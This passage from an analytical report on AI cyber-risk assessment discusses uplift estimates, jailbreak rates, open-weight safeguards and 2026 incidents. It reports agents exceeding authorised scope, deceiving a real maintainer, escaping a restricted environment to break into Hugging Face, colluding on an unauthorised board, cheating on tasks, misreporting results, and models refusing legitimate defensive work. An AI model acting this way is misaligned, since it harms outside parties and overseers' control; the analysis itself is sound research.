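The weakest part of the method is the link between a solved task and a change in what attackers achieve. Experts estimate that link, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score to uplift in any of the factors. They defend the use of experts by pointing out that the nuclear industry also relies on expert estimates for rare accidents. But nuclear engineers can test pumps and valves, so experts in that industry can base more of their estimates on measurements.

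Experts could partly make up for the lack of data if they knew how uncertain they were. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed more with the group. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts weren't much less confident when their view was far from the group's. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the group was right.

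Uplift trials could replace the experts' judgement for individual steps. A trial of malware creation would settle most of the disagreement in the pilot, at least for the models and people tested. But a trial can't measure how many new criminals a model will attract, and researchers can't recruit a state's top cyber unit to take part.

Researchers could test the whole formula by predicting next year's damage from this year's benchmark scores and comparing the prediction with the actual damage, but causes other than AI can also change the result. Murray and colleagues cite figures for LockBit, a criminal service that rents out ransomware. Its users received an average of about $30,000 per ransom in 2024 and about $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the service. A forecast that AI would double the average ransom would have looked badly wrong that year, even if AI had made each attack more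 effective. Researchers would need to follow many kinds of attack for several years to separate the effect of AI from that of other causes.

### Updating the estimates with new evidence

In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using Bayesian networks to bring more evidence into such estimates (*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*). A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. When new evidence changes the estimate for one quantity, the network recalculates the rest.

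SaferAI's scenarios are already Bayesian networks in form, and they use experts' fixed estimates to convert a benchmark score into an estimate of damage. Jackson and colleagues would add results from attempts to break safeguards, reports on what criminals are doing and counts of past incidents as inputs, and they would revise the estimates regularly.

Twenty well-documented cases, for example, would do more to resolve the disagreement in the pilot than another workshop. One group put the chance of creating working malware with a model that can solve the fourth puzzle at 58%, and the other put it at 33%. Suppose an assessor considers the two estimates equally likely to be right, then learns that 12 of 20 attempts with such a model succeeded. That result is about 21 times as likely if the higher estimate is correct, so the assessor's confidence in that estimate should rise from 50% to about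 95%.

Such cases are rare. Criminals seldom publicise their failures, and victims report only the attacks they notice, if they report them at all. If the eight failures stayed hidden, the assessor would see 12 successes in 12 attempts and become almost certain of the higher figure. A network can correct for hidden failures only if somebody estimates how many there are, which again requires expert judgement.

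Jackson and colleagues illustrate their proposal with phishing, which they divide into quantities such as how realistic the messages are, how well criminals choose targets, and how many messages they send. They cite an experiment by Heiding and others (2024) in which 54% of people clicked on links in automated, personalised e-mails. Messages by human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing e-mails had a click rate of 12%. Which quantities automation changes therefore depends on the attacker. It would make a click 4.5 times as likely for a criminal who now sends ordinary messages, but would only save time for one who already writes expert messages.

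Jackson and colleagues' figures on the number of attacks are harder to use. The Anti-Phishing Working Group observed 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. The number rose fourfold, but the rise began more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't explain all of it. A network that attributed the whole rise to AI would overestimate the effect of the next model. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may overstate a threat because the companies that publish them sell protection against it.

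The most valuable part of the proposal is a set of checks on the network. One check is whether the network would have predicted an attack campaign from only the information available beforehand. A network that repeatedly passed this check would deserve more trust than one that experts merely found plausible. It would also need to predict quiet periods correctly, because a network that always forecasts more attacks will appear successful whenever attacks increase.

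### Defenders with the same tools

SaferAI leaves new defences out of its scenarios because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster. But if defenders can use the same models to repair software, some of the probabilities in the formula should fall.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested seven AI systems in five software environments with no published solutions. Four environments contained real flaws that the researchers had investigated, and the fifth was a variant they had constructed. In some runs a system had to exploit a flaw, and in others it had to repair the same flaw without breaking the software. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

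| Environment | Attack score | Repair score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Attack scores were higher than repair scores in three of the five environments and lower in the other two. Claude Opus 5 averaged higher on attack (0.60) than on repair (0.22), while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged higher on repair (0.23) than on attack (0.13). The tasks had different scoring rules, so equal attack and repair scores don't represent equal ability. The researchers also chose software they knew well, and five environments are too few to represent software in general.

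In a second comparison, Heldt and colleagues used 209 flaws that were already public. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 of them and repaired 178, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175. The two models are almost equally good at repair, but the older one is worse at attack. A defender would therefore do about as well with either, while an attacker would clearly prefer GPT-5.5. An assessor should look at both scores and not just the difference between them, which would suggest that the older model favours defenders and the newer one favours attackers.

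A repair that stops one exploit may not stop others. Heldt and colleagues tried further exploits on software where the original no longer worked, and at least one succeeded in 92 of 524 tests (18%), though some of these tests ran before the system had finished its repair. In another experiment, an attacking system could read the defender's changes before responding, and it won 115 of 117 rounds. The attacker also won if the repair broke the software, so that figure makes defence look worse than it was. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail. The systems also often overrated their own repairs. In the nonpublic environments, 9 of the 12 repairs that a system claimed were complete received less than full marks.

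The example with 100 criminal groups can also include repairs. AI has raised the probability of the last step to 0.3, and the damage is $12 million. Suppose half of the victims now use AI to repair the flaw that lets attackers in, which lowers the probability of the first step from 0.5 to 0.25. The damage falls to $6 million, or to $7.2 million if attackers can get around a fifth of those repairs. It would return to the original $4 million if two thirds of the victims had repairs that attackers could not get around.

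A repair score measures only whether a system can write a fix. To prevent an attack, somebody must also find the flaw before the criminals do, and the victims must install the fix. In SaferAI's small-business ransomware scenario, the gang mostly exploits known flaws that victims have neglected to fix. Murray and colleagues describe a real group, Ghost, that attacked organisations in more than 70 countries this way. Fixes already existed for those victims, so a model that writes better ones would not have helped them.

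## Comparing ratings with observed conduct and harm

Repair scores and hacking scores come from tests. Evidence from outside the tests now includes several years of crime statistics, some accounts of attacks in which people used AI, and a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems broke into real organisations or tried to. Researchers can compare these records with the ratings, but every record lacks something a proper comparison needs.

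### What a test of prediction needs

To test whether ratings predict harm, researchers would have to choose the ratings before they knew about the harm, because anyone looking back over dozens of benchmarks can probably find one that rose shortly before a rise in crime. They would also need a count of harms, collected in the same way for every system, and a measure of exposure, such as how many people used each system or how many times it ran. They would then need to compare the results with what happens when people have a weaker system or none.

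Adjusting for the number of users can reverse a ranking of models by harm. Suppose model P has a rating of 150, 10 million users and 40 known intrusions, while model Q has a rating of 140, 100,000 users and 2 known intrusions. The higher-rated model P has more intrusions in total, but model Q has five times as many per user.

Ratings and harm can rise together over the years even if neither affects the other. Comparing models of the same age avoids this problem but leaves few to compare. If ratings and harm rates had a true correlation of 0.5, researchers would need harm rates for about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

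Researchers would learn little from even good counts of rare disasters. A model that causes one disaster a year on average has a 37% chance of causing none in a given year, and a model that causes two has a 14% chance, so a year without a disaster is weak evidence about which kind of model people are using.

| Record | Ratings available beforehand | Count of harm | Exposure | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
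| Phishing complaints, 2022 to 2023 | Not for phishing | Complaints from victims | Unknown | The year before |
| AI companies' reports of misuse | For released models | Only cases the company noticed | Unpublished | None |
| AISI's 122 cyber test runs, July 2026 | For the leading models | No known harm, but AISI counted unsanctioned actions | Known | Seven models |
| Break-ins during AI companies' own tests, 2026 | For released models | A few cases | Unpublished | None |

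The AISI runs come closest to a proper test, but they measure conduct in an unusual setting. The data on ordinary crime is much poorer. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited.

### Why attackers adopt a tool

Lukošiūtė and Swanda name four factors in attackers' adoption of AI tools: cost, scale, ease of use and evasion of defences. These factors appeal to different attackers. Lower costs attract criminals motivated by money, while the ability to attack many targets at once attracts states as well as criminals. Ease of use matters most to inexperienced opportunists. Any attacker will prefer a tool that gets past existing defences at least as often as the old method.

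For phishing, language models seemed to satisfy all four, yet attackers' observed use stayed low and reported phishing did not clearly rise in 2023.

Someone who had applied the four factors in November 2022 would probably have predicted a wave of AI-written phishing, so the list is more useful for finding relevant questions than for forecasting. It includes no estimate of how large a saving must be before a criminal changes methods.

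The complaint figures also measure harm rather than adoption of AI. If every phishing gang had replaced its writers with ChatGPT in 2023 and sent the same number of messages, the gangs would have made more money, but the number of complaints might not have changed. A flat count is therefore better evidence that fluent writing wasn't what limited phishing than that criminals ignored ChatGPT.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda give an older example of a capability that led to little documented harm. In 2013 researchers showed that tiny changes to an image can make an AI system misidentify it. Their paper has more than 18,000 citations, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda find no documented case of criminals using the mathematical methods developed in this research to harm a working system. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

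This precedent is only partly relevant to hacking. Attackers could make little money by fooling an image classifier, whereas ransomware gangs already have a profitable business that a better hacking tool could expand.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested models as assistants that answer an attacker's technical questions. Models from early 2025 answered most of the questions but were only moderately accurate, and the researchers judged the risk to be moderate. None of the 100 questions covered how to get into a network or spread to other machines, so the result applies to a fairly narrow kind of help.

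### AI in recorded attacks

The evidence has grown since then. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Anthropic described the best-known case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them.

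Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets, built the scaffold and gave the model a false account of the job's purpose. They also stepped in to make perhaps four to six decisions in each operation, such as whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it and which data to take. The model's reports sometimes listed passwords as working when they were not, or public information as secret, so somebody had to check the results.

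If the estimate refers to working time, the 10% to 20% that people still did would limit the group to five to ten times its former pace, however fast the model became. Anthropic was describing misuse of its own product. It had no comparison group, so the report can't show how many of the break-ins the same people would have managed without AI.

The case still shows that a low rating can be badly misleading if read as a limit on what a model can contribute to an intrusion. Anthropic detected the campaign before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model to which AISI gave an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes under a small token budget. The spies supplied a scaffold and the judgement that their model lacked, and they could accept failure at most of their targets.

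Ordinary criminals seem to use AI more selectively. Sanabria, writing in September 2026, sees evidence that they use it to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of attacks. He argues that attackers avoid extra work unless they have to do it, which fits their continued reliance on old flaws. But he expects them to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job.

If Sanabria is right, harm may stay flat for years while ratings rise, then increase sharply when a complete attack becomes cheap and reliable. A straight line fitted to past ratings and harm would not predict that increase. However, he bases his view on his experience as a practitioner rather than on a count of attacks, and victims may not be able to distinguish an attack that uses AI well from any other.

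Reports from AI companies will also tend to undercount harm from the models with the weakest safeguards, because developers can't monitor downloaded models.

### Refusals and open weights

Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on TechCrunch, reports that SaferAI compared the model with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind them on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test.

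AISI also found that GLM-5.2 was slightly less capable than the closed models. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, and about as well as a model seven months older on other tests. But ranking models by what an ordinary user can get them to do, rather than by skill, would put GLM-5.2 far ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks.

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model on 30 requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). It refused none of the 10 tasks that stated no malicious purpose but required it to build exploits over as many as 300 turns.

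GLM-5.2's refusals therefore seem to depend more on what the user admits to than on how dangerous the work is. They will stop a criminal who reveals the purpose of a request, but a slightly more careful one can leave it out. The difference in what users admit to also explains how SaferAI could report no refusals while CAISI reported many.

CAISI calls even these results a lower bound on the ease of misuse, because it left the models' trained refusals in place, and people who download the weights can remove them.

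A rough calculation shows how safeguards can reverse a capability ranking. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for flaws in Chrome's software, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 38%, with the outer layer of Opus's safeguards switched off. If a model's usefulness to a criminal is proportional to its score multiplied by the share of requests that get past its safeguards, then GLM-5.2 is more than five times as useful when all requests get past its safeguards and 10% get past Opus's. Opus 4.8 would be more useful only if more than about 55% of requests got past its safeguards.

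The proportional assumption is crude. It fails for an attack that only the stronger model can carry out, because GLM-5.2's lack of refusals then gives an attacker no advantage.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has raised the same problem at a higher level of ability. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company trained it specifically to find software flaws. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. Such a delay gives defenders some time but does not affect what people can do with the weights once they are published.

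Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has good reason to test its own models against simple attacks before anyone else does. The GLM-5.3 result is consistent with CAISI's result for the model's predecessor, but the Claude result needs independent confirmation.

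Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked for many kinds of request. Their developers can fix them for every user at once, but Z.ai can't recall the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

### Safeguards that stop defenders

SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because a commercial model had refused to help. Siddik explains that the investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code for analysis, and that the commercial safeguards could not distinguish this from an attempted attack. High refusal rates can therefore increase harm.

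Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, makes a broader case for open models, arguing that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both points are compatible with the July attack, whose victim was a company full of AI specialists, since few hospitals could have set up their own copy of GLM-5.2 during an attack.

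A developer can also give defenders special access without releasing the weights. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The number of attacks prevented is unknown. It depends on how many of those flaws the software's users have since repaired, and how many of them criminals would have found.

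### Ratings of safeguards and conduct

Some organisations now publish ratings of the factors that capability ratings omit. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks in early December 2026. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The table gives three of the tracker's measurements for models from November. The first two are the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets past the safeguards against chemical or biological weapons. The third is the share of ordinary tasks on which an agent cheated.

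| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |

Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, and its sister model Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs. Differences this large between models released within a week of each other can't come from the general growth of AI ability over time. An assessor needs this kind of information in addition to a capability rating.

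These low rates are for a single attempt, and misusers can try more than once. In 20 independent attempts, a rate of 1.4% would give a 25% chance of at least one break, and 5.7% would give a 69% chance.

Real attempts to break a model's safeguards aren't independent, as Gray Swan's own competitions show. In a November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times (2.8%). The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If each message had had the same 2.8% chance, anyone who sent that many would almost certainly have succeeded, yet only 1,179 people (26%) did. Some of the others probably gave up early, but the successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that a minority know how to break models and can do so repeatedly.

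The average break rate is higher than a typical misuser could achieve and lower than a skilled one could, and the skilled misuser matters more for rare and severe harms. Break rates also don't measure whether the model's answer was correct or whether anyone could act on it, so evaluators need to combine them with a capability rating and an uplift trial.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI unintentionally collected some of the best evidence on propensity over three days in July 2026, while testing seven models on cyber challenges in a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. AISI declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering it.

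The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the agent tried to reach its simulated target through outside software. It created a GitHub account and tried to persuade the volunteer who maintained a real project to accept its code. Scientific American reports that the volunteer rejected the code and that AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI called the agent's conduct the clearest example it had seen of sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour by an AI agent against a real person without specific instructions.

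| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing 17 actions with 2 exaggerates the difference somewhat, because one run can contain several connected actions and Mythos 5 had more runs. Such actions occurred in 21% of Mythos 5's runs (95% interval 11% to 35%) and 3% of the other model's (1% to 15%). If both models were equally likely to take such actions, a difference this large would occur only about 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

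That calculation treats the runs as independent, which they may not have been. Scientific American reports that some agents left accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. If one Mythos 5 agent made misconduct easier for the next, the nine runs are weaker evidence than nine independent runs would be.

The zeros for the other five models are ambiguous. A model may have stayed within the rules because it was not disposed to break them, or because it failed to generate a plan that involved the outside world. Only a test in which all the models are able to break the rules can distinguish between these explanations.

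AISI's setup also contributed to the incident. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape. According to OpenAI, AISI wanted them to be able to download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. The instructions listed the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but did not cover how they could use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers that screen GPT-5.6 Sol's work.

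It is unclear how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was dealing with a real person. A model that believes everything is part of an exercise may be doing what it thinks the exercise requires. The volunteer would have suffered the same harm either way, but the remedies differ. Clearer instructions might stop a mistaken model, but a model that knowingly deceives people needs different training or much stricter limits on access.

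### Two tests that rank the same models differently

OpenAI says in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes results from OpenAI's test, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

AISI's results suggest the opposite. It had moved its tests into a complete simulation that imitated outside people and projects. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), another article in The Next Web, reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

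Socket, which sells protection against such attacks, criticises OpenAI for omitting the outside findings from its launch announcement. The findings appear in the system card, the technical document that accompanies the model.

The two results don't necessarily contradict each other. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so it combines propensity with ability:

share of runs with a completed attack = share in which the model tries × share of tries that succeed

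If both models had tried in 40% of runs, Astra would have needed to succeed in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16% to produce AISI's figures. Astra is better at hacking, so some of the difference probably comes from skill, but the published percentages don't show how much. Evaluators who want to measure propensity should report attempts separately from successes.

The tests may also give models different opportunities to misbehave. A model can learn to respect a boundary that its instructions state clearly and still take an unusual route that they never mention. If so, OpenAI's 0% would be accurate for the situations OpenAI tested but would be a poor predictor of behavior in AISI's. Propensity ratings are harder to use than capability ratings because a small change in the situation can reverse the order of two models.

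The damage a model does depends on both how often it attempts attacks and how often those attempts succeed. A better-behaved model can still do more harm than its predecessor if its success rate rises by more than its attempt rate falls. For example, if it attempts half as many attacks but succeeds four times as often when it tries, completed attacks double.

### Break-ins during tests

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best documented case of AI systems entering a real organisation. Siddik notes that OpenAI was running the test without the classifiers it uses for ordinary customers. The agents found a way out even though, according to Siddik, they could reach the outside world only through an internal service for downloading software.

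METR investigated the agents' records and published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the test was scored. A rating of a single agent working alone would not have covered cooperation on this scale, although the cooperation clearly depended on each agent's own skill.

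Anthropic's incidents came about differently. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a report by Anadolu Agency, says the tests went back to April. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model were involved, and malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Siddik adds that another company supplied the test environment. The instructions described an offline simulation, but the environment was connected to the internet.

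A model that attacks what its instructions describe as a practice target is following them. Some of the models may have had reason to doubt the description, and a more cautious model might have stopped to check. But the wrong configuration explains much more of the outcome here than in the Hugging Face case, where the agents had to overcome the restrictions on them.

| Incident | What ability made possible | What access and configuration contributed | What propensity contributed |
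| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Getting out of a restricted environment and into another company's systems | An imperfect barrier, with the usual classifiers off | Agents went beyond the test to learn about its scoring |
| Anthropic's three cases | Getting into real organisations' systems | A live connection in a supposedly offline exercise | Unclear, because the instructions described a simulation |
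| AISI's runs | Planning an attack through outside people and software | Deliberate internet access without rules for its use | Large differences between models under similar conditions |

Attributing a percentage of the Hugging Face break-in to ability makes little sense because the causes multiply, as in the damage formula, so removing any one of them prevents the harm. A much weaker model could not have broken in, and neither could the same model on a computer with no connection. A high hacking score was a good reason to expect that a break-in was possible, but estimating how likely it was would have required knowledge of the barrier and of how the agents behaved under pressure to score well.

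Siddik treats both companies' accounts as preliminary because the companies were involved in the events, and notes that neither account establishes how often such incidents happen. The rate depends on the number of comparable tests, since three break-ins in 300 would be alarming but three in 3 million would suggest that containment usually works.

Even the number of incidents is uncertain, because the companies were slow to notice them. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. Anthropic disclosed its cases at the end of July, more than three months after the earliest of the tests. It had found them by reviewing old evaluations, so a company that reports no incidents may just not have done such a review.

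## Setting limits for release and regulation by score

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can measure the harm it causes, so they rely mostly on tests. Their safety frameworks usually define capability thresholds in words, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, but tests produce numbers. Somebody therefore has to decide which results would show that a model has or lacks such an ability.

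### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the methods that AI developers in the forum commonly use. The quickest is to compare a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that is safe without special safeguards, it should be no more dangerous. If it scores about the same as a model that is safe only because of its safeguards, it should also be safe with similar safeguards.

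Comparing a new model with those already released works mainly for models behind the frontier, since the most capable model has nothing stronger to be compared with. It can also let standards loosen gradually. If a new model could score 2 points above its predecessor on the Epoch index and still count as similar, ten releases could cover the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 without any of them prompting a closer review. Comparing every model with the same fixed reference would prevent that.

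When developers can't clear a model by comparison, they can test for a bottleneck, a skill that experts believe would-be attackers now lack and would need to cause severe harm. If novices fail to make biological weapons mainly because they can't do the laboratory work, developers test whether the model can help them do it successfully. If it can't, the bottleneck remains even if everyone has access to the model. This conclusion depends on the experts having identified the right bottleneck.

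If no bottleneck seems to remain, developers can run an uplift trial that simulates a large part of the attack, much as Hong and colleagues did in the laboratory. Their trial took eight weeks, which helps explain why developers try quicker methods first.

### What a pass or a fail can prove

A test used to rule out a harm should be easier than causing the harm, but a test used to show that a model can cause it has to be about as hard. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, quotes Anthropic's reasoning for one set of exploit-writing puzzles: real systems run more complex software and resist repeated attempts, so a model that can't solve the puzzles is unlikely to be much use in a real operation. Solving them is much weaker evidence that a model would be useful, because a real operation includes difficulties that the puzzles leave out.

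The table shows the difference with invented numbers. Before the test, an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy, strong elicitation | 98% | 40% | 38% | 0.8% |
| Easy, weak elicitation | 70% | 30% | 37% | 10% |
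| Hard, strong elicitation | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |

Failing the easy test is very reassuring if elicitation was strong. If elicitation was weak, a model that fails still has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, because many dangerous models also fail. Failing the hard test barely changes the estimated chance of danger. Passing the easy test raises that estimate, but the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

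Developers often have a model that has passed an easy test but no result from a hard one. They then can't rule out the harm or show that it is real, so they have to decide on other grounds.

### Company levels in practice

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of cyber capability without using benchmark scores. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help.

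OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, because it could not rule out that level. The model's system card calls the classification a precaution. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra and had paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter controls. On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model.

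Astra's release began two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. A Critical rating therefore determined who could use which abilities but did not prevent the release.

Anthropic's decisions about biological weapons risk have followed a similar pattern. In 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections because it could not rule out dangerous abilities, but it judged the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold. Stein-Perlman objects that Anthropic didn't explain which tests the Sonnet finding depended on. The tests matter because a model can be less capable than Opus 4 and still be unsafe.

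By June 2026 the question was whether models had crossed a higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that this help fell short of the threshold. A complete test would involve making a new weapon, so such a finding has to rest on partial tests and expert judgement.

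### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's threshold for automated research looks much easier to check because it contains a number. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to make, or expect to make, as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. In the second case, it must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

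In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Reviewers from METR read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

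METR also spent 11 weeks on a wider study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, with access to internal test scores, data on training and staffing, and about 15 interviews. The main result, as quoted by thezvi, is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before.

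The estimate depends partly on unreleased models and on how one analyses the scores. An earlier calculation without the newest internal models gave about 1.7, according to thezvi. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4, according to Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that the jump shouldn't count as a faster trend.

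| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to earlier progress |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's private figures for the August report | 1.97 |
| Benchmark growth since October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, various methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other companies' models | 1.4 |
| With a one-off jump for Mythos | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

We can't tell from any of these figures whether the true factor is above or below 2. If we treat the interval around 1.9 as a probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true value is above the limit. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with this uncertainty, but the August report's wording depended on it.

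Whether Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled can also depend on the baseline. Its policy refers both to the fastest sustained progress it has seen without AI and to the pace it could have managed now without AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so its actual pace is only about 1.7 times what it could have managed without AI.

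Other evidence suggests that AI helps substantially, but it is hard to convert into a speed. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR's own trial with programmers showed that such impressions can be very wrong. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. However, its finding covers well-specified tasks, and progress may be slower on work that is harder to grade.

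Anthropic had the right to redact the study, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This weakens Ord's objection somewhat because, as the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to him, the benchmark scores weren't the main reason for METR's conclusion. But it also means that outsiders can't check the main reasons.

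Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. That is a real drawback of publishing, but a government body with access to the full report could check it without publishing anything. thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for its evidence.

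METR has some independence. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Its team also disagreed about parts of the analysis.

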